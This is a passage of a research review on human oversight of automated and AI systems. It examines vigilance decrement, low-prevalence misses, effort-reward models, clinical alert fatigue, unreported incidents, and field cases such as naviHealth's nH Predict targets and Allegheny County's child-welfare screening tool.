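Mackworth also had some people do the two-hour test while they waited for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but they detected many more skips after it came. This suggests they could have detected more all along. Another group watched a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth warned them to be on high alert when it did. The warning had no effect.

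Watchers also did better when Mackworth told them their results. Many experimenters have since found the same, although *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) lists four published exceptions. Feedback can help even when it is false, as long as people believe it describes their performance.

Watchers learn from this kind of feedback how many signals they caught. An overseer who doubts that corrections work would instead need to know what happened after a signal was caught. The clock test could not provide this information because nothing depended on whether anyone reported a skip.

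### Failing to see and declining to report

A watcher can miss a signal by not seeing it, or by seeing something and not being sure enough to report it. Signal detection theory separates these with two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell signals from everything else. Response bias, written c, reflects how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Both depend on the hit rate H, the share of signals that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-signals that the person reports by mistake:

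d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A higher c means the person is more reluctant to report.

Suppose an overseer sees 100 faulty outputs and 100 sound ones in the first hour of a shift, and the same numbers in the third hour. The overseer catches 80 of the faulty outputs in the first hour but only 60 in the third. Comparing the number of false alarms in the two hours shows whether the overseer has become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, less willing to flag outputs, or both.

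| | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Third hour, if the overseer has become reluctant to report | 60 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Third hour, if the overseer has become worse at telling outputs apart | 60 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In both versions of the third hour, the overseer misses twice as many errors as before. The reluctant overseer can still distinguish good outputs from bad as well as before but flags only the clearest cases. Perceived futility could cause this, since someone who expects most corrections to have no effect may save the effort for blatant errors, and so could fear of blame. An organisation that counts only the errors its overseers miss cannot tell reluctance from a loss of sensitivity.

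Researchers disagree about whether most of the decrement during a watch comes from growing reluctance to report a signal rather than falling sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment that found more reluctance, lower sensitivity and more lapses, which are moments of inattention when a person misses even an obvious signal. Later studies using the same method found that only reluctance and lapses reliably predicted the decrement. The disagreement has lasted partly because many experimenters report only hit rates or reaction times, which can't separate the explanations.

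### Why detection falls

People who have just done a vigilance task rate it as tedious but mentally very demanding (Grier et al., 2003). This counts against psychologists' earlier view that watchers became drowsy because they had too little to do. It fits the depletion theory, in which sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource that only rest can restore. The theory explains why a break helped Mackworth's watchers and why harder tasks tend to produce steeper declines. Its main weakness is that nobody has established what the resource is. Some researchers suggest glucose in the brain, but the evidence is inconclusive.

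A rival theory is that the task is too monotonous to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. People do report more stray thoughts as a task goes on, and they often perform better when the task is more varied or engaging.

The opportunity-cost theory treats the drift as a decision, usually an unconscious one. People weigh what they gain by staying on the task against what else they could do with the same attention. They give the task less attention as it comes to seem less worthwhile, though their capacity doesn't shrink. This theory predicts that payment will help, and *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that it can, although Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which rewards helped only briefly.

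Perceived futility fits best into the opportunity-cost theory. If catching an error achieves nothing, almost any other use of an overseer's attention is better. In a related theory, the psychologist Robert Hockey proposes that people become mentally fatigued when a task is demanding and they also feel little control over what they are doing. If Hockey is right, feeling that intervention is futile could itself tire overseers, so an assessor who finds an exhausted overseer should not rule out futility as the cause.

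Robison and colleagues used feedback to test the theory that attention is depleted against theories that it goes elsewhere. In their first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each and pressed the spacebar whenever they saw a zero rather than a D or a backward D. The task lasted nine minutes, with a ten-second pause after each of its five blocks. During the pause, half the students saw their accuracy for the block as a percentage, while the others saw only that the block had ended.

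Sensitivity fell clearly from the first block to the last in the students without feedback and hardly changed in those with it. Some of this difference came from a jump in performance after the feedback group saw their first score, but their later decline was also smaller. A second experiment, with 99 students and a task twice as long, produced a similar result. Feedback also reduced the growth in reluctance. Since both groups had the same pauses, it is hard to see how reading a percentage could have refilled a depleted resource. A defender of depletion could reply that the feedback persuaded students to use more of what they had left.

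Robison and colleagues found no benefit from feedback in the third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university. In an unplanned analysis, they found that feedback most helped people with lower scores on reasoning tests. Students in the third experiment had much higher scores than those in the first, which could explain why feedback showed no benefit. But the experiments also differed in location, and because the analysis was unplanned, the explanation needs its own test.

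One compromise between the theories holds that people's total capacity stays constant while their ability to direct it weakens. In support of this, *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control decline together, though Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively small. They conclude that no unified theory yet explains the vigilance decrement in all its forms. They also note that the familiar curve, which drops steeply at first and then more slowly, describes a group average and rarely fits individuals well. A manager therefore can't assume that a particular overseer's attention will decline after 30 minutes.

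The theories imply different remedies for people designing oversight jobs. If attention runs out, overseers need rest, but if they are directing it elsewhere, they need a better reason to focus on the system. Seeing that their corrections last might be such a reason, though no experiment described here tested this.

### When errors are rare

Overseers of a good AI system have to look for something that is rarely there. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When the researchers reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

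Rare targets still lead to fewer misses in total. In 100 images, a 7% miss rate with 50 targets means 3.5 misses on average, while a 30% miss rate with one target means 0.3. But each rare target is about four times as likely to be missed, which matters if a single miss can bring down a plane.

The leading explanation is that rarity shifts two thresholds. People want more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up searching sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, people searching for rare targets inspect less of the display before answering that no target is there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that earlier research consistently found a change in response bias and little change in sensitivity. Some extra reluctance to report a target is reasonable, because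 a doubtful shape is less likely to be a weapon when hardly any bags contain one.

Feedback can make this problem worse. When targets are rare, people who learn after every image whether they were right are mostly told that there was nothing to find, and they come to expect nothing. Wolfe and colleagues compared two similar sets of experiments and found that people missed more rare targets when they got this feedback. By contrast, in a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, summaries that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them too ready to report one. The feedback that helped in the experiments by Robison and colleagues also came as a summary, and the targets were not very rare, at one character in six. An overseer who gets a green tick after each approved output might similarly learn to stop looking, even if every tick is accurate.

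Most other remedies have not helped much. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Motivation seems to help somewhat, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a smaller low prevalence effect in more motivated searchers.

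### A choice that made no difference

Watching for signals gives people little sense of control, even when they do it well. Dember, Galinsky and Warm (1992) observe in *The role of choice in vigilance performance* that what people do in such tasks has little or no effect on when signals appear. They asked whether a feeling of choice would make people more committed to the task.

Eighty students watched a bar of light flash 40 times a minute and pressed a key when a flash was shorter than usual, which happened once in 40 flashes. The experimenters first asked half of the students to choose between an easy version, in which the short flashes were much shorter, and a difficult one, but then assigned everyone to a version at random.

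Detection fell in both groups over the 50-minute watch (the abstract gives 40 minutes), but it fell considerably less among students who thought they had chosen. Choice did not significantly affect the average detection rate over the whole watch or the rate of false alarms. Dember and colleagues infer from the false-alarm result that choice helped students perceive the signals and did not just make them readier to press the key. This inference is a little shaky because false alarms were rare, at around 1 to 3%, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Across all students, false alarms and detections both fell over time, which suggests that everybody became more reluctant to respond.

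The fake choice helped people without changing what their responses achieved, as the false sense of control did in experiments on stress. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people also do better on vigilance tasks when they can set the pace.

### Effort as an investment

The expected value of control model makes the opportunity-cost idea more exact. "Control" here means mental effort, such as concentrating and resisting a habitual response, and not influence over events. People choose the level of effort that gives the highest expected payoff after they subtract what the effort costs them:

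expected value of effort = P(reward at that level of effort) × size of reward − cost of effort

In the model, how hard people try depends on how much effort raises their chance of a reward. If a bonus arrives 80% of the time whatever they do, the expected reward is high, but trying harder only adds work. The efficacy of effort is how much the result depends on how well a person performs. The model predicts that people will try less when efficacy falls, even if they receive as much reward as before.

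Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested this prediction in three studies, with 21, 44 and 35 people. Participants did the Stroop task, in which they see the name of a colour in coloured letters and must respond to the letters' colour while ignoring the word. This takes effort because reading is automatic. Before each word appeared, a picture showed them how much money was at stake and whether their performance would decide if they got it.

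In the first two studies, the stake was either $0.10 or $1.00. On half the trials, a fast and accurate answer always earned the money. On the others, participants received it at random, as long as they responded. Frömer and colleagues matched the rate of random payment to each participant's recent success rate on the trials where performance mattered. This resembles the yoked groups in experiments on learned helplessness, except that each person experienced both conditions and knew which one was coming.

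People gave correct answers faster when performance mattered, but the effects were small. The difference was about 15 milliseconds in the first study and 6 in the second, which was less than 1% of the second study's typical response time of around 650 milliseconds. In the third study, where efficacy took four values between 25% and 100%, the estimated slope was about 4 milliseconds. Participants made no more errors when they answered faster, so they were not trading accuracy for speed.

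In the first two studies, making performance matter sped up correct answers at least as much as a tenfold increase in reward. Raising the stake from $0.10 to $1.00 made correct answers about 10 milliseconds faster in the first study and 5 in the second. In the second and third studies, a larger reward also had a greater effect when performance mattered, as the model predicts if people multiply the reward by the difference their effort makes. The first study showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. In the second study, a brain signal associated with preparing to concentrate also showed this pattern just before the word appeared.

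However, participants still tried fairly hard when their performance made no difference. Frömer and colleagues suggest that they may have disliked making errors, or found it hard to keep switching between trying and not trying. They may also have learned from ordinary life that effort is usually rewarded, and found it difficult to set that belief aside for a few seconds at a time. Any of these could keep an overseer trying through a week in which interventions had no effect. The belief that effort is rewarded would presumably weaken after a year of ineffective corrections.

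Yamaguchi and Nishimura (2018), in *Modulating proactive cognitive control by reward*, found a similar contrast. Participants identified the colour of a square while ignoring the squares on either side. Before some trials, they saw a picture of a treasure box, which meant they could earn points. They responded faster after seeing the box when the points depended on a correct answer, but it had little effect on their overall speed when the points came at random. The study tested the two kinds of reward in separate experiments, so this comparison is less tightly controlled than the one by Frömer and colleagues.

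These participants adjusted their effort in response to accurate information, and did not need to be helpless to reduce it. They increased it again within seconds when a new picture indicated that performance mattered. If overseers work the same way, paying less attention to a system that discards corrections may be a sensible response that ends soon after the system is repaired, provided they learn of the repair and believe it.

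### When careful checking stops paying

The model can be applied to an overseer with some made-up numbers. A careful check catches 80% of errors and costs 2 units of effort. A glance catches 20% and costs 0.2. A correction that lasts is worth 100 units to the overseer. Let *e* be the share of outputs with an error and *p* the chance that a correction lasts. To keep things simple, errors that nobody corrects stay in place, so *p* is also the contingency of a correction. The expected values per output are:

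careful check = 80 × e × p − 2

glance = 20 × e × p − 0.2

Careful checking is better than glancing when the extra 60 × e × p it adds is greater than the extra 1.8 it subtracts, so e × p must exceed 0.03. Glancing is better than not looking when e × p exceeds 0.01.

| Share of outputs with an error | How often corrections must last for careful checking to pay | How often corrections must last for a glance to pay |
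|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 30% of the time | More than 10% of the time |
| 5% | More than 60% of the time | More than 20% of the time |
| 3% | Never pays | More than 33% of the time |
| 1% | Never pays | Never pays |

When 10% of outputs contain errors and 90% of corrections last, a careful check is worth 5.2 units and a glance 1.6. If a software change reduces the share of corrections that last to 20%, a careful check loses 0.4 units and a glance gains 0.2. The overseer should now glance, and will catch 20% of errors instead of 80%. The overseer is still as skilled as before, trusts the AI no more than before, and knows that one output in ten is wrong.

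Rare errors and ineffective corrections discourage attention in the same way because the value of checking depends only on the product of the error rate, *e*, and the share of corrections that last, *p*. Halving either one reduces that value by the same amount. Improving a system can therefore leave more errors in its final output. Suppose corrections always last and the error rate falls from 4% to 2.5%. At 4%, the overseer checks carefully and misses 0.8 errors per 100 outputs, but at 2.5% the overseer only glances and misses 2.

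A low error rate can also make overseers look helpless when they are not. Suppose an organisation repairs a system that used to discard corrections, tells its overseers, and sees no improvement in their checking. They might be helpless, or they might not believe the announcement. But if only 2% of outputs contain errors, careful checking would not be worth their effort even if every correction lasted. An assessor should therefore find out the error rate before concluding that the overseers have failed to learn that the system now works.

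The thresholds depend on the invented costs and values. If a lasting correction were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, careful checking would be worthwhile whenever e × p exceeded 0.003. At a 1% error rate, that would require more than 30% of corrections to last. The relevant value is the correction's value to the overseer, who may gain nothing personally from preventing a loss that would cost the employer millions. Real people probably don't switch from checking to glancing at an exact threshold, and the participants who kept trying when their performance made no difference didn't follow the formula strictly.

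### Short sessions and small stakes

The tasks in the experiments by Robison and colleagues lasted 9 to 18 minutes, and Mackworth's lasted two hours, but overseers may do the same job for years. Shalev considers it an open question whether the decline seen within minutes in modern tasks is the same phenomenon as the slower decline that Mackworth studied. Neither kind of experiment can show what happens when people return each day to a system that discarded their corrections from the day before.

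The rewards were also small. Students in the study by Frömer and colleagues could earn a bonus of up to $10, and many participants in the other experiments worked for course credit. Their mistakes, such as missing a zero on a screen, harmed nobody. High stakes might keep people attentive for longer. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of people reading mammograms whose sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall over time. But they also cite studies of automated driving and military monitoring in which detection did decline, so serious consequences don't guarantee attention.

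The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, because experimenters make people keep watch when they would not choose to. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar failures occur outside the laboratory. If Hancock is right, the experiments may be more relevant to oversight, because employers also make people keep watch, and few people would spend their day approving an AI system's outputs if it were not their job.

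Frömer and colleagues also told participants truthfully, before every word, whether their performance mattered. Overseers rarely get such information, so they may wrongly believe that intervening is futile, and that belief could reduce their attention as much as a correct one does.

The model also predicts that raising the stakes will help least where corrections are least effective, because people multiply the value of a result by the difference their effort makes. If corrections never last, raising the stakes should not help at all. For example, reminding radiologists how dangerous a missed haemorrhage is may make them check more carefully if their corrections reach the surgeon, but have very little effect if the software erases them. These small experiments support the prediction only weakly.

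## Field studies of alarms, incident reports and overrides at work

People at work answer alarms, report errors and disagree with algorithms for years, often with a patient's health or their own job at stake, so they are a better guide to how overseers behave than students who watch a screen for nine minutes. However, workers also let errors pass because they trust the system, are tired, lack skill or fear punishment. Researchers have rarely asked them whether intervening seemed futile, so it is often hard to tell whether futility was the reason.

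### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

When a clinician opens a patient's record or prescribes a drug, the software may interrupt with an alert, such as a reminder that a flu vaccine is due or a warning that two drugs interact badly. The clinician can accept or dismiss it. Medical researchers call a dismissal an "override", but because the software is checking the clinician, dismissing an alert is more like ignoring an alarm than correcting a machine.

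Clinicians dismiss between 49% and 96% of alerts, and researchers usually blame "alert fatigue". *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two versions of this explanation. Under the overload version, clinicians receive too much information to pick out the useful alerts. Under the desensitisation version, they get used to an alert, so they should accept it less often as the months pass.

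Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, a rate that had little room to fall, so the reminders are more informative about any decline.

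Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any one reminder. By this estimate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and just under 10% at five. The number accepted per 100 visits would also fall, from 60 to 56 and then 49.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder about the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, which suggests that being busy was not enough to lower acceptance.

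These comparisons are between clinicians, so cause and effect may be hard to separate. Clinicians who get many reminders also tend to have sicker patients, although the analysis partly adjusted for this. Low acceptance might also cause repetition, since a reminder that a clinician dismisses may well return later.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their introduction. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a fall, and patients who came in late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Two rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and three had no clear pattern. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, especially since an earlier randomised study found that doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36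 weeks.

Futility is a poor explanation for most of these dismissals, because accepting a reminder has an immediate effect, such as opening the form to order a test. Many dismissals were probably correct. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to check by hand, but they note that clinicians often know things about a patient that the software does not. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, perhaps because they have less training in pharmacology, so a low acceptance rate can be a sign of skill.

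However, the dismissals often did not last. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. They had to give the same answer repeatedly, much like an overseer whose corrections disappear overnight. They kept responding, presumably because the alert interrupted their work until they did. Interrupting people this way can make them respond without making them read the alert.

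### The cry-wolf effect

People respond less to an alarm that is often false, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Ancker and colleagues suggest that it may reflect probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as they expect it to be right. If 5 in 100 alarms are real, they respond to about 5. Unless they can tell which alarms are real, they will miss about 95% of the real ones.

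The villagers in the fable doubt that there is a wolf. If the boy saw a wolf but kept quiet because he knew nobody would come, that would be perceived futility. In the effort model described earlier, both false alarms and perceived futility make people less attentive, the first because there is rarely anything to find and the second because finding it achieves nothing. If asked privately about a particular alarm, a person affected by false alarms would say it was probably wrong, while a person who thought responding was futile might say it was probably right.

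The two problems overlap when an alarm is accurate but staff can do nothing useful about it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' heart rate and breathing, covers 48 studies of alerts, whose effects were mostly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Staff who received many "false or non-actionable" alerts ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched them off. The review counts false alerts, which give nurses a reason to distrust alarms, together with accurate ones they can do nothing about, which give them a reason to feel that responding is futile, so it can't show how much each contributed.

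Other alerts are accurate and useful but come at the wrong moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one clinician described dismissing a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status because they had opened the chart for something else. Another interviewee said the alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, and so felt no fatigue. Staff who have stopped relying on alerts may seem relaxed, so an employer can't rule out the problem by asking whether they are tired of them.

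False alarms probably don't fully explain why people dismiss alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that removed irrelevant drug alerts. Its pharmacists had dismissed 93% of alerts before the change, and they still dismissed 86% afterward. The remaining alerts may still have been mostly useless, or the pharmacists may have kept dismissing them out of habit.

### Incident reports that nobody answers

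Hospitals ask staff to report errors and near misses so that somebody can fix the cause. These reports take effect slowly, and the person who made the report usually doesn't see the result. The same is true when an AI overseer reports a broken update instead of correcting each output by hand.

Many hospital staff rarely file reports. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77.4% of the staff surveyed had filed none in the past 12 months, and the figure in a similar survey in Qatar was 66.8%. Some of them may have had nothing to report, but among American doctors and nurses asked about errors they had noticed, about 35% said they had reported fewer than a fifth of their own errors.

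In Kuwait, 31.3% of staff said that a lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting incidents, and 30.3% blamed long and complicated forms. Indonesian nurses in *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting* doubted that managers were committed to telling them what had happened to their reports. In *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African public hospitals, a nurse said of getting no feedback, "I feel there is no point in me reporting something."

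This is about as close to perceived futility as the hospital studies come. But the nurse added that the silence "really puts you down", so part of the problem may have been feeling ignored. A junior doctor in the same study was less motivated to report because doctors didn't know what happened to reports or whether they did any good, which is weaker than believing that reporting doesn't work. The hospital might have been acting on every report without telling anyone, in which case staff who gave up would have been mistaken.

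According to *Identifying barriers and benefits of patient safety event reporting toward user-centered design*, people who filed reports experienced the lack of feedback as a loss of control. They wanted to know whether the report had gone through, whether anyone had reviewed it, and what had changed as a result. Only the last kind of feedback would show them that reporting made a difference, so a hospital could send an automatic receipt for every report and its staff could still not know whether reporting was worthwhile.

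Staff may fail to report incidents because of fear rather than missing feedback. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviews 110 articles that together mention barriers to reporting 748 times. Fear of adverse consequences, such as blame or a lawsuit, accounts for 161 of these mentions, more than any other barrier. The reporting process accounts for 110 and the characteristics of the incident for 92. The counts don't measure how many reports each barrier prevented.

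Some staff don't know what to report or how. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of nurses' reporting, includes a survey of 229 nurses in Jordan, of whom only 52.8% were confident about what counted as a medication error. It also includes a survey of 251 critical-care nurses in Iran, where the barriers within the same hospitals included fear of blame, lack of training and lack of feedback. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* describes an Australian survey in which more than half of the doctors and more than 40% of the nurses thought that the form took too long or that the incident was too trivial. A doctor who doesn't fill in a long form for a trivial incident may still believe that reporting works.

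People may also be mistaken, or not fully honest, about why they don't report. *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting* surveyed 158 health workers at a hospital in Uganda, and 65.2% agreed that punishment by the administration was a common barrier. Yet the barriers that people perceived had no significant association with whether they reported incidents. With so few respondents, the survey could have missed a modest association, but the result is a reason not to assume that the barriers people name are what stops them from reporting. It is easier to write on a questionnaire that nobody gives feedback, which puts the responsibility on the hospital, than to admit to being afraid or not making the effort.

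### Silence from futility and from fear

The management researchers Detert, Burris and Harrison compared futility and fear as reasons for keeping quiet at work in a 2010 article, which BusinessDay reprinted. The 439 full-time American employees they studied, from the Cornell National Social Survey, gave a sense of futility as their most common reason, ahead of fear of retribution.

A later article co-written by Burris, quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015), gives figures from the 2009 survey. In it, 26% of respondents had withheld information about problems or ideas for improvement because speaking up felt futile, and 20% had done so because they feared personal consequences. If both percentages describe the same 439 people, the gap is only about twice its standard error. In another study, of a large multinational company, futility was 1.8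 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from direct supervisors.

These surveys are the best evidence that perceived futility is a common reason for silence at work, although they cover employees in general and not people who oversee machines. They also don't show whether the employees were right that speaking up was futile, since some of their managers might have acted on the ideas.

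Fear may matter more in the hospital studies because an incident report often reveals the reporter's own mistake, while a suggestion for improving a process usually doesn't. Correcting an AI system seems closer to making a suggestion, since the mistake is the machine's, so futility would matter relatively more for overseers. But an overseer who reports an error today may fear having to explain why they approved the same error last week.

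All of these surveys cover only people who are still in the job. If confident people tend to leave unresponsive workplaces, as Bandura predicted, the surveys will miss many of those who took the problem most seriously. Survey scores for perceived futility could even fall at a workplace because the people who felt it most strongly had resigned.

### A 1% target at naviHealth

An employer may also side with the algorithm over the overseer. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, described this at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States. NaviHealth managed nursing-home and rehabilitation care for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to public health insurance for older and disabled Americans.

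Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with similar ones in a database of 6 million and predicted how long the patient would need to stay. Case managers, who were therapists and other clinicians, followed the patients' progress. When the predicted date came, they could press for more days or recommend that payment stop, and company doctors made the final decision. Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful for understanding a patient's likely needs, but they complained that after UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020, managers turned the predictions into deadlines.

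According to internal documents, naviHealth set case managers a target in 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it tightened this to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined total for a case manager's patients. One case manager had 27 patients at the time of the reporting, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their stays would have totaled 459 predicted days, and a 1% margin would have been fewer than five days. One patient who needed another week of treatment would have put the case manager over the limit, unless another patient went home early.

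Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, was fired in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She said a heavy caseload had caused the delays.

Requests for more days often failed. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that company doctors were cutting off patients whom the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and told the employees to keep documenting their cases. Lynch and the other former case managers whom Ross and Herman interviewed for a later article said the company denied most of their requests for extensions.

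If this is accurate, case managers had good reason both to see requests to extend care as futile and to fear making them. The target counted the days that patients actually stayed, so a request hurt a case manager's figures only if it succeeded. Those who expected to succeed therefore had reason to fear the target, while those who expected to fail had little reason to ask. Managers also questioned employees who repeatedly tried to extend care, so even failed requests could draw scrutiny.

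A small penalty is a stronger deterrent when requests rarely succeed. Suppose a case manager values an extra week for a patient at 100 units. If 80% of requests succeed, asking is worthwhile unless the effort and expected penalty together exceed 80 units. If only 20% succeed, that threshold falls to 20 units. A case manager who doesn't ask in the second case might truthfully blame either the penalty or the low chance of success, and a survey that allowed only one answer would not capture their combined effect.

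The employees still complained in writing, asked for explanations and went on recommending care, which fits Bandura's prediction of protest better than it fits learned helplessness. The reporting can't show how often case managers stayed silent, because nobody counted the times they wanted to ask for more days and didn't.

Patients' relatives also found that a correction might not last. In July 2022, Gloria Bent won two appeals against naviHealth's decisions to stop paying for the care of her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery. The company issued a third denial a few days after her second win, and she lost that appeal. Her husband went home with a fever and returned the next day to hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis.

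### The company's account and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged employees to do so. It said company doctors made those decisions under Medicare's rules. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and that supervisors never used it alone to judge an employee.

The interviews were mainly with former employees, five for one article and three for another, most of them anonymous. People who have left a company and agree to speak to reporters are likely to be more critical than those who stayed, so the bias is in the opposite direction from the hospital surveys'. The internal documents are stronger evidence because they show the target, though not how strictly managers enforced it.

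The company has since described its employees' powers differently. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators may approve ongoing care themselves but may not deny it. If they can't tell whether Medicare covers a stay, they refer the case to one of about 122 company doctors. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,000 coordinators work on continuing stays.

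If coordinators could already approve more days in 2021, they had real power to overrule the prediction, and only pressure from managers would have stopped them. In that case they held back out of fear. If doctors routinely overturned the coordinators' recommendations, as the former employees say, that power was partly fictitious and a sense of futility was justified. The memorandum describes how the company works now, so both accounts could be true of different years.

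The memorandum comes from a lawsuit that patients' families filed in November 2023, accusing UnitedHealth of using nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The judge dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise to members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The documents could show whether disagreeing with the algorithm harmed coordinators' careers. The court did not decide whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

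*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back, because at a hearing on 1 September the judge moved the deadline for the families' expert evidence to October and asked both sides to propose other extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

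The lawsuit's claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate is often repeated. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had unusually strong cases, so the error rate for everyone else could be much lower. Still, if the allegations are right, appeals usually worked but almost nobody made one. Part of the reason might be that patients wrongly thought an appeal was futile, but many were very ill, and some may not have known that they could appeal.

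### Call screeners who kept overruling the score

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with an algorithm much more freely. They decide whether to "screen in" each report, which means sending someone to investigate the family. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but workers could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

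For some time the tool displayed some wrong scores because a fault wrongly set some of its inputs to zero, although most scores were still correct or nearly so. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated what the scores should have been and compared both versions with the workers' decisions. They covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that workers had no discretion over, such as reports of sexual abuse.

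The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had it, because the county investigated as many as it had resources for, but they chose different reports. Of the cases that deserved the mandatory label according to the recalculated scores, they investigated 58% before they had the tool and 71% after.

They also overruled it often. They turned down 34% of the cases in which the screen showed the mandatory label, even though turning one down required a supervisor's approval. When the label was wrong, they turned down 43%. The Polish clerks overrode their system in fewer than 1% of cases.

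The workers were particularly good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Their judgement seems to have been sound, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores in this range were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the range. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, which they clearly discounted only at the top of the scale.

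A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool would have calculated without the fault. Even a correctly calculated score can be a bad guide to whether to investigate a family. A wrongly labelled case might have deserved an investigation anyway, so the 57% that workers investigated were not necessarily all mistakes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the results. The workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also made these decisions without a score before. People who start the job after the tool arrives won't have that experience and might follow the score more closely. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers not to check the records.

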